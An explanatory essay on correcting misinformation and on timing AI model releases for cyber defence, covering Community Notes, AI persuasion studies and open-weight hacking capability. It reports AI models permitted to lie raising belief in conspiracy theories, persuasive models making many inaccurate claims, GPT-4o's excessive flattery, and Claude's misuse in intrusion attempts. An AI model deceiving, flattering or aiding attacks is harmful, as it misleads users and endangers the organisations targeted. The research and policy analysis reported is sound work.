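In 2018 Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published an analysis in *Science* of about 126,000 stories shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Fact-checking organisations had judged them all. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and users were about 70% more likely to repost a false story than a true one.

The sample contained only stories that fact-checkers had chosen to check, so it left out most ordinary news. In 2021 Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander used the same data to compare true and false stories that had reached equally many people. According to Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, the chains of reposts looked alike. False stories spread further, but apparently in the same way. Neither analysis compared how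 fast a false story and its own correction spread, because the true stories were about other things.

### How late the corrections arrive

Community Notes, X's system for correcting posts, makes that timing possible. Volunteers propose notes that add context to a post and rate one another's proposals. A note appears under the post only when people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. This rule makes it hard for one political side to attach notes to the other's posts, but collecting the ratings takes time.

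Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. Notes appeared on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a group of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, weighted to match its views, likes and reposts up to the time its note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, posts with notes gained 46.1% fewer reposts than the comparison predicted. Over the whole life of the post, the reduction was only 11.6%, because about three-quarters of the reposts had happened before the note appeared.

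The researchers also divided the posts into four equal groups by how long the note took. The second column below can be calculated from the other two.

| Note appeared after | Share of reposts already over | Fall in later reposts | Fall in all reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 50% | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 72% | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 89% | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 98% | 6.2% | 0.1% |

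Half of the notes took more than about 23 hours to appear, and by then most of the sharing was over. The slow notes would have achieved little even if they had persuaded every reader. X has since changed the system to show notes sooner, but *Needs More Ratings* (2026) still says that notes have historically arrived after roughly 80% of a post's engagement.

Adding notes faster would not make them a complete remedy. Among the posts that got notes fastest, notes roughly halved later reposts, so a note that appeared together with the post might still leave about half of the sharing. It might leave somewhat less, since preventing a repost also prevents any it would have led to. Views fell by 13.5% after a note appeared, much less than reposts, though anyone who saw the post after that could also see the note. Very late notes seem to have drawn attention to posts that people had stopped reading.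 Among the posts that got notes slowest, views grew 13.6% more than expected and replies 27% more, but likes and reposts did not.

*Needs More Ratings* cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show one. Some of those posts may not need correcting, and the strict rule helps keep published notes accurate. In one check of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97% were entirely accurate.

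### Notes written by AI

In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed letting both people and AI write notes, with only people rating them. That September, X began letting AI systems propose notes under much the same arrangement.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that their AI writer, the most active of the AI writers, wrote 52% of the notes that appeared on X in June 2026 while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. They work for SpaceXAI, the company that runs X. The number of notes appearing each day has grown by 86% since AI writers started. On posts where both their system and another writer proposed a note, their system's note came first 60% of the time.

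AI has shortened the drafting step, but drafting was only part of the delay. AI writers find posts through lists that X compiles when users request a note or show doubt in some other way, such as asking X's chatbot whether a post is true. Half of the posts on the longest list were already more than three hours old when added, and half of those on the shortest list, which needs the most requests, were more than ten hours old. After the AI writes a note, about ten people still have to rate it.

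Miller and colleagues measured when notes were proposed, but a note may then wait a day for ratings, so readers may not be seeing notes much sooner. By their figures, the notes from their system that appeared drew about 13% more views each than other writers' notes. They attribute the extra views to speed, but the system also favours posts that many people are likely to see, which would also raise views.

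In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker ran their own AI writer, which was slower than human writers. Of the AI's notes, 13.07% earned a helpful rating, compared with 18.02% of notes by people, though fewer of the AI's notes were rated unhelpful (1.12% against 4.13%). Late notes collect fewer ratings, which may account for much of the AI's lower success rate.

The volunteers who rate notes, like the open-source maintainers who receive too many bug reports, have more work than they can handle. More than half of the notes without a verdict have fewer than ten ratings, and X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit each day. Letting AI rate the notes as well would speed up this step, which is the slowest, but it would give people who distrust X or its AI less reason to believe the notes. Miller and colleagues treat it as a founding principle that users decide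 which notes appear.

### Why a corrected claim still has influence

In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave volunteers a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report suggested that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials there, and a later one withdrew this. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* recounts that the volunteers' answers to questions about the fire still drew on the claim about flammable materials, even when they remembered the correction.

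After a correction, people usually rely less on a false detail, but often still more than people who never read it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. One explanation is that people build a mental picture of an event and don't fully revise it when they learn that one piece was wrong. *The continued influence effect and situation models* reports evidence for this view, which would also explain why a correction works better if it gives another cause to replace the false one.

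The influence that a false claim keeps after it is corrected is robust but may be small. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove this influence. The remaining effect was a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect relationship.

Research on claims about science produced a much gloomier result, which caused a dispute. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled 75 studies in a 2023 paper and concluded that attempts to debunk such claims "were, on average, not successful". After they corrected some errors, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

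*Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) showed that the average combined studies of how far a correction moved people away from a false belief, counted as positive, with studies of how much of the false belief remained, counted as negative. Simmons compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Counting the five pounds lost as positive and the five not lost as negative gives a total of zero, as if the diet had done nothing. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) made the same objection in the journal that had published the original paper.

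Simmons analyzed the two groups of studies separately and found that people corrected their beliefs by 0.48 standard deviations and kept 0.39 standard deviations of the misbelief. He warns against relying on either number because the studies differ so much. Still, the numbers suggest that a correction undoes roughly half of the misbelief.

Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to* *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend their method but agree that corrections work. Their separate estimate of the effect is 0.39 standard deviations. They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which a correction failed, so the true effect may be smaller. I think the critics are right about the average, because a measure of what a correction did can't meaningfully cancel out a measure of what it left undone.

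Corrections also wear off. In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), fact-checks changed beliefs at once, but the change had largely faded within two weeks. Reminding people of the correction made it last longer. Repeating a false claim likewise reminds people of it. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants on the tendency to rate a statement as truer after encountering it before. The effect of a single correction may therefore fade while people go on hearing the false claim for months.

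Some fact-checkers used to worry that a correction could strengthen the false belief, called a backfire effect. *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021) argues that later research and news coverage exaggerated the early evidence for this. Corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. Repeating the false claim to correct it doesn't seem to do harm either. In one recent eye-tracking experiment, *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, reminding readers of the original claim made the correction work better.

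### AI arguing for and against the same beliefs

The closest test of the symmetry claim in this field is to have one AI model both plant a false belief and remove it. The work began with removal. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. In conversations of about eight minutes, GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk some of them out of the theory and chatted with the others about something else.

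On a 0-to-100 scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second, or about 20% in each. In the first experiment, roughly a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale. The researchers followed up with participants after ten days and two months and found no sign that the effect had faded. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

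These results are much better than those of ordinary corrections, but the comparison isn't exact. The participants had agreed to a conversation, the AI could answer each person's own evidence, and few people spend eight minutes reading a fact-check.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI could also promote conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. The models had permission to lie in all but one experiment, where the instructions required accurate arguments.

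| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o as sold | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When GPT-4o had permission to lie, its arguments for and against a theory were about equally persuasive on average, and among the three newer models neither direction was consistently stronger. But with the first version of GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of people who heard the case for it.

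GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories and argued against them instead, so belief in them fell by 14 points even among people it was supposed to convince. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its power to mislead by about two-thirds but barely reduced its power to correct. Developers can therefore reduce a model's power to mislead more than its power to correct, but users can undo this on an open-weight model.

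The misled participants then learned that the AI had deceived them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation. In the second experiment, it ended 3.2 points lower than before the first conversation. One participant started with 49% confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The first conversation raised this to 99%, and the second lowered it to 10%.

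The experiment is strong evidence that the power to mislead can come with an equal power to correct. The same model did both, so this holds for the one who misleads as well as for the tool. But the experiment also removed almost every step usually needed to correct a false claim. The researchers knew who had heard which lies, and everyone received a correction within minutes, along with an admission of deceit. Leaving people misled would have been unethical, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted or how well a correction would have worked a month later.

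The findings on sharing are more encouraging for defenders. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to publish it. Hearing the case against a theory lowered the share who would publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by less than nine points with any model. People who half believe something may be reluctant to say so in public. If this holds on real platforms, misleading a person adds fewer supporting posts than correcting a person removes, which matters because the harm compounds through sharing. However, the posts were hypothetical, and a campaign that runs its own accounts doesn't need its audience to share anything.

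### Persuasion on a larger scale

The largest study of AI persuasion concerns political opinions, many of which are neither true nor false. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a *Science* paper led by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. The average conversation moved opinion about 9 points out of 100 towards the AI's side. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model and settings would move opinion about 16 points, and 26 among people who initially disagreed. For GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

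The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive combination, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, and 30% of them were inaccurate, so a fact-checker would have nearly seven errors to correct per conversation. The greater difficulty is that nobody else sees what a chatbot told one voter in private, whereas X's users can ask for a note on a public post.

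When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was not measurably more persuasive. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models which produce many facts eventually run out of reliable ones. It adds that there is little evidence of anyone using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale, and that people may not choose to have long political conversations with AI outside an experiment. That last doubt applies equally to AI that corrects false beliefs, because the people who hold those beliefs must also be willing to talk to it.

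The study also suggests that holding back the largest models would do little to limit persuasion. With further training, a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop persuaded people about as well as a version of GPT-4o.

### Correcting a claim before the facts are known

An AI can draw on decades of rebuttals to conspiracy theories about the moon landing, but new theories appear before anyone has evidence against them. Within a week of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11% believed it. The gunman had left no manifesto, and investigators knew almost nothing about his motives.

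Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested AI conversations on 472 people in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and on 1,042 people about a week after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, participants' belief in their own theories fell by about 7 points compared with a control group. This was about half the effect on older theories, although the people and the theories were different. Because little was known about the Trump gunman, the AI relied less on facts and more on advice to wait for them. A plain list of the known facts was less effective than the conversation. The results suggest that a correction can help before investigators have finished their work.

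### Warning people in advance

A warning that arrives before the false claim avoids the delay of a correction, but, as with stockpiled vaccines, someone has to guess what is coming. On 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, American officials announced that Russia was planning to film a fake attack as a pretext for invasion. They could do this because they had intelligence about the plan, but fact-checkers seldom have such information.

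Some false claims are predictable, though. Losing candidates and their supporters have alleged fraud after many elections, so officials can explain beforehand how they check and count ballots. John Carey and colleagues (2025) found that such explanations increased confidence in elections in the United States and Brazil, as did later corrections from credible sources.

When nobody can predict the false claim, the alternative is to teach people to recognise misleading arguments in general. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed short lessons of this kind as YouTube advertisements, and viewers became about 5% better at identifying the techniques they had learned about. The method is cheap, but the gain is modest. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues (2024), quoted by Chan and Albarracín, conclude that correcting a specific claim generally reduces belief in it more than training people beforehand.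 Corrected claims also keep influencing people who have been warned that this happens.

Evidence is mixed on whether a correction also protects people against later false claims. Costello and colleagues surveyed some of their participants again after the second assassination attempt on Trump in September 2024. The odds of believing that the truth about this attempt would stay hidden were about half as high among people who had discussed the first attempt with the AI. But when they ran a similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment, asking about an attack on a church in Michigan, they found no such difference.

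### What people did because they believed it

Nearly all of this research measures what people believe or say they would do, and changing a belief doesn't reverse what somebody did while holding it.

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American shares lost about $136 billion in value within minutes, then regained nearly all of it a few minutes later, after the agency and the White House had denied the report. Even after this unusually fast and effective correction, investors who had sold at the bottom had still lost money to the people who bought from them.

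Parents who refuse a vaccine because of a false claim can change their minds, but vaccination protects the child only if it comes before infection. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The journal retracted it twelve years later. In the meantime, the share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% to 80%. Parents who changed their minds could still have their children vaccinated, and many did. But when measles broke out around Swansea in Wales in 2012, many of the roughly 1,200 reported cases were older children who had missed the vaccine as infants, and one man died.

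A correction published after an election comes too late to change any votes. Ballots are secret, so nobody can identify the votes that a lie influenced, and the only way to undo them is to rerun the whole election. Romania's constitutional court ordered a rerun in December 2024, after intelligence reports of a covert online campaign for Călin Georgescu, who had won the first round of the presidential election. Romanians voted again five months later, and by then the authorities had barred Georgescu from standing.

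## Giving defenders the model first

If a remedy takes longer than the harm, defenders can try to start earlier. An AI developer can help by giving a new model to chosen defenders before anyone else, so they can repair weaknesses while attackers still have older tools. Anderson's formula for software flaws suggests how much this could help, since attackers could need up to five times as long to find a way in when only defenders had the source code. People who doubt that AI favours defence can also support the proposal, because a head start helps even if attacking is easier.

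### The adaptation buffer

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner named this period the "adaptation buffer." It starts when people can see that AI will soon have a dangerous ability and ends when anybody can get a model that has it.

Toner was arguing against trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation permanently. Training the best model costs more every year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing centre can often run on a gaming laptop just a couple of years later. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had fallen like that, inspectors would eventually have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Even without that problem, controlling nuclear weapons took decades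 of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling how AI spreads gets harder as more developers build it, and that such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones.

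Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a new ability by months or a year or two. Researchers can also get better at forecasting new abilities, which gives defenders more time to prepare without keeping a model from anybody.

Much of the preparation she has in mind needs no AI. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery from large cyberattacks, and stockpiling protective equipment. Such preparation matters most for pathogens, because even five months' early access to a model would have covered less than half of the time between the design of a COVID-19 vaccine and its first public dose.

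Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. AI might advance so fast that several threats arrive at once, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave defenders a head start of this kind in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing. It explained in May that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model, and that other companies would soon build equally capable ones.

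Its partners used the time to fix flaws in their software. Besides Mozilla's fixes to Firefox, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

On 9 June Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. The company had at first considered Mythos too dangerous for public release, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reported that Fable 5 has safeguards that redirect risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic was working with the US government on who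 received it, and the users would be a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

The public therefore waited only about two months for most of what a Mythos-class model can do, but defenders kept their head start in hacking ability. The safeguards seem to work, at least against ordinary users, since Claude Fable 5 refused every hacking puzzle in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without some of the restrictions.

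A developer can reserve some of a model's abilities for chosen defenders only while it controls access to the model, so the head start Anthropic gives defenders lasts until another company publishes a model that is as good at hacking.

### How far open-weight models trail

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, researchers tested two leading open-weight models, found the closed models that had performed about as well, and counted the months between the release dates.

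They used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to problems that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a set of cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over from end to end. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

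On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months before it. AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on these results. In its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than the estimate suggests. It fell short of a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best when it was released.

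The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. For the price of one attempt with Claude, an attacker can make dozens with DeepSeek, which partly makes up for its lower skill.

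AISI points out several limits. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The researchers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so those models may be slightly better than they looked. The results concern hacking, so they don't show how far open-weight models trail in biology. They also don't show whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring.

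At first it seemed they might not. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the chain once in ten attempts, and the best closed models six or seven times. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best models gained full control on about 20 and Kimi K3 on none.

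Moonshot's next model caught up with the June frontier. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that the company had deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking before publishing it. Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that it matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, summarises the results:

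| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with basic protections, attacker starts inside | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Finished 2 of 10 |
| Harder version, attacker starts outside | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none, but got to step 21 of 23 |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

Ten or twelve attempts are too few to rule out a modest difference between the models. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any requests, and each successful run cost about $42. It came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the lag has hardly changed since July, although the model that arrives after that lag is now much more capable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved the hardest network in every completed run, and AISI expects open-weight models to reach that level during 2027.

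The Glasswing partners who started in April had about seven months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. By then, open-source maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

### Whom restriction delays

A lag between release dates doesn't show how long any particular person or organization has to wait. A foreign intelligence agency might steal a closed model within weeks, while a village clinic might take years to make use of a model that anyone can download. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this difference mathematically.

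Commey considers three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute, meaning another model good enough for the same job. They might steal one, train their own, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign release. Scattered defenders, such as small organisations and volunteer maintainers, can also look for substitutes but have less money and fewer options. Opportunists will misuse a model only if it is easy to get.

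A developer in this model can keep its AI closed, give it to defenders first and publish it later, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none. If it keeps the AI closed, each group finds a substitute after a random time. A group with a rate of λ per year waits 1/λ years on average, and its chance of having a substitute within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Publishing the weights raises that chance to 100%, an increase of e^(−λt).

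Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. If opportunists have no other route at all, the position after one year is:

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one within a year | Added by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Scattered defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunists | No substitute | 0% | 100 points |

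Restriction delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. With these rates they do, which supports the complaint that restrictions disarm people who obey them. But if attackers had a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, publishing would add 82 points for attackers and 22 for defenders. The order can also change if the AI is much more useful for attack than for defence.

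The argument that attackers will get capable AI anyway may be right about a state agency. It is weaker for opportunists, because nearly everything they gain comes from publication. The same is true of the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

In Commey's model, publishing can be better overall if sophisticated attackers would soon find a substitute for the AI anyway. Suppose that, if they had no substitute, publishing would leave society 60 units worse off than keeping the AI closed, after counting all benefits and harms. Suppose also that they would do 100 units of harm if they had the AI from the first day. Publishing is then better if they would have had a substitute for more than 60% of the time anyway, with later years counting for less. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, that happens when their average wait for a substitute is below about 1.9 years. But if opportunists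 would do enough damage, or if being unable to recall published weights matters enough, keeping the AI closed is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find a substitute.

With the illustrative values, giving defenders the AI first is the best option, slightly ahead of publishing it with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of values that Commey tried, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6%, giving defenders the AI first in 31.3%, keeping the AI closed in 18.3% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. Keeping the AI closed was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

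Keeping the AI closed was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least misuse by opportunists and 38.2% of those with the most. The speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes made less difference: keeping the AI closed was best in 25.3% of the slowest quarter of combinations and 12.9% of the fastest. In this model, the damage less capable people would do with the technology matters more than whether China or organised crime will get it anyway, which is what the public argument is mostly about. Commey lists the damage from less capable people among six quantities that nobody has measured.

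### Whether the head start is long enough

A head start protects people only if they finish deploying their defences before attackers get a substitute and before the developer releases the AI to everyone. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this. Let m be the yearly rate at which a chosen defender finishes deploying protection, s the yearly rate at which attackers get a substitute, and w the length of the head start in years. If the two times are independent and each event is equally likely on any day, the chance is

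m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)w))

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that the defender finishes before the attackers get a substitute. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of these events happens before general release.

Suppose defenders need three months on average (m = 4), attackers need six (s = 2) and the head start lasts half a year. The fraction is 4/6, the bracket is 1 − e^(−3), or 0.95, and the chance is about 63%. Changing one number at a time gives:

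| What changes | Chance that protection comes first |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% |
| Head start lasts a year | 67% |
| Head start has no end | 67% |
| Attackers need a year on average | 73% |
| Defenders need one month on average (m = 12) | 86% |

Doubling the head start barely helps, because by then the attackers have probably found another way. Cutting the time to deploy from three months to one helps far more. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years, attackers need three months, and a year's head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

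If many defenders have the same odds, 63% is also the average share who are protected in time. Real defenders vary widely. Mozilla released fixes within weeks, but at most 39% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by 22 May had a patch on 2 November. That is a patching rate of at most about 1.1 a year. Using that rate in the formula, with the attackers and the half-year head start unchanged, gives about 28%. This figure is rough because some reports needed no patch and users take time to install patches.

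The assumption that attackers are equally likely to succeed on any day fits theft, which could happen tomorrow, better than it fits waiting for an open-weight release, which takes months to develop. If attackers got their substitute at exactly six months, instead of at a random time averaging six months, the defenders' chance in the basic case would rise from 63% to 86%. By this measure, protecting the weights from theft can help defenders as much as cutting their deployment time to a month.

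### A game about release timing

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask how long a developer should wait. They describe a three-player game in which the developer decides when a defender and an attacker each get its new AI model, and the two then race to deal with the same software flaws over 48 weeks.

The attacker has to find a flaw and build a working exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. Each week, a player attempts one step and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI available. Once the patch is released, users install it on about 11% of machines a week, so full protection takes another nine weeks. The attacker can also study the released patch to work out the flaw.

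Nobody has measured these weekly probabilities directly. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who estimated them for five models from published test results. Adding up the average time for each step gives the following times for a single flaw when both sides have the same model:

| Model on both sides | Attacker has an exploit (weeks) | Defender releases a patch (weeks) | All users protected (weeks) |
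|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 | 44 |
| o4-mini | 23 | 21 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 | 19 |

Landolt and colleagues write that the attacker is ready before the defender can release a patch, but by their own estimates this is true only from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. With older models, the patch came before the attacker was ready, but full protection came after. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the attacker became more than five times as fast, while full protection became only a little over twice as fast, because the defender has more steps to complete and AI doesn't shorten the nine weeks of installation.

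In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left the defender's losses almost unchanged (13.8 before, 13.2 after). Giving the defender Mythos Preview while the attacker still had Claude Opus 4.6 cut the losses to 9.5. By the table's figures, the defender would release a patch after 10 weeks and the attacker would need 12. The result comes from the difference between the two sides' models, combined with the defender's longer list of steps. Withholding the new model from both sides also creates no difference, so it doesn't help the defender the way a head start does.

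In the game, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one. Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated probabilities and found that some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. The finding that a head start helps is more robust than the estimate of how long it should last, which depends on how much the laboratory is assumed to lose by waiting. The game also assumes that the attacker can get the new model only when the laboratory releases it, which leaves out Commey's main concern. A 24-week head start beginning with Mythos 5 would have lasted longer than the four and a half months Moonshot needed to match that model.

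### Who counts as a defender

Under this policy, a handful of companies decide who counts as a defender. A developer may favour its customers, reject applicants because of their country, or overlook people who don't know how to apply. Defenders who get access may have to show the developer confidential material, and can lose access at any time. ORF Middle East raised similar objections to relying on models that only approved organisations may use.

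Commey adds that keeping an AI closed protects the developer's subscription income and its hold over customers, whether or not this makes anyone safer. If other people bear the harm when outsiders can't build defences with the AI, the developer may restrict it more than is good for society to protect this income. A developer can also be too open, publishing weights to win users or undercut a rival while other people suffer the misuse.

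Supporters can reply that chosen defenders also protect many people who were not chosen. Firefox users, for example, benefit from Mozilla's early access to Mythos without having access themselves. This works well for widely used programs but badly for weaknesses specific to one organisation, such as a hospital's misconfigured network. Defenders without early access still have the latest open-weight models, as most attackers do, but they are worse off than a state agency that has stolen a better model.

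Supporters can also point out that the power is temporary. Toner distinguishes delaying a release to gain time from permanent control, which she expects to be invasive and ineffective. Commey suggests tying the head start to concrete results, such as tested patches, and to help for organisations that can't deploy patches alone. However, a developer that waits for slow defenders to finish could keep extending its control. A fixed end date prevents that, but may leave the slowest defenders exposed.

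Governments could help decide which defenders get access first. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house meant to check AI-assisted reports of flaws and pass them to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. This gets findings to defenders who have no access to the AI. But it gives one government some of the choice that companies had, and it doesn't resolve the complaint of defenders in countries that Washington distrusts.

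Safety filters blocked the investigators during the emergency at Hugging Face. For emergencies like this, Commey proposes that operators of critical infrastructure keep an approved model on their own machines, or that developers offer identified responders an emergency mode that records everything they do. Commey also wants developers to record who received early access, how long those defenders took to deploy protection, and how often the developers turned away legitimate defenders. Without such records, nobody can distinguish a head start for defenders from "privileged access that never became protection".

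## Model releases that cannot be recalled

A head start for defenders lasts only while a developer controls who can use its model. Publishing the weights permanently ends that control. The harms that follow may still be reversible. If an attacker uses a downloaded model to lock a hospital's files, the hospital can restore them from backups and patch the flaw that let the attacker in. But nobody can take the model away from the attacker, or from anyone else who has a copy.

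### What a developer can do after finding a danger

Suppose a developer discovers, a month after launching a closed model, that the model is much better at hacking than it appeared in testing. Every request passes through the company's own computers, so the developer can search past requests for misuse. It can add a filter that blocks dangerous requests or sends them to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. It can close the accounts of people who misused the model and warn their targets. If that isn't enough, it can shut off all access to the model.

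Companies have done most of this already. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Over the next ten days Anthropic closed the group's accounts as it found them, and told victims and the authorities. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, found that the new version flattered people excessively, and began restoring the old one three days later, without users having to install anything.

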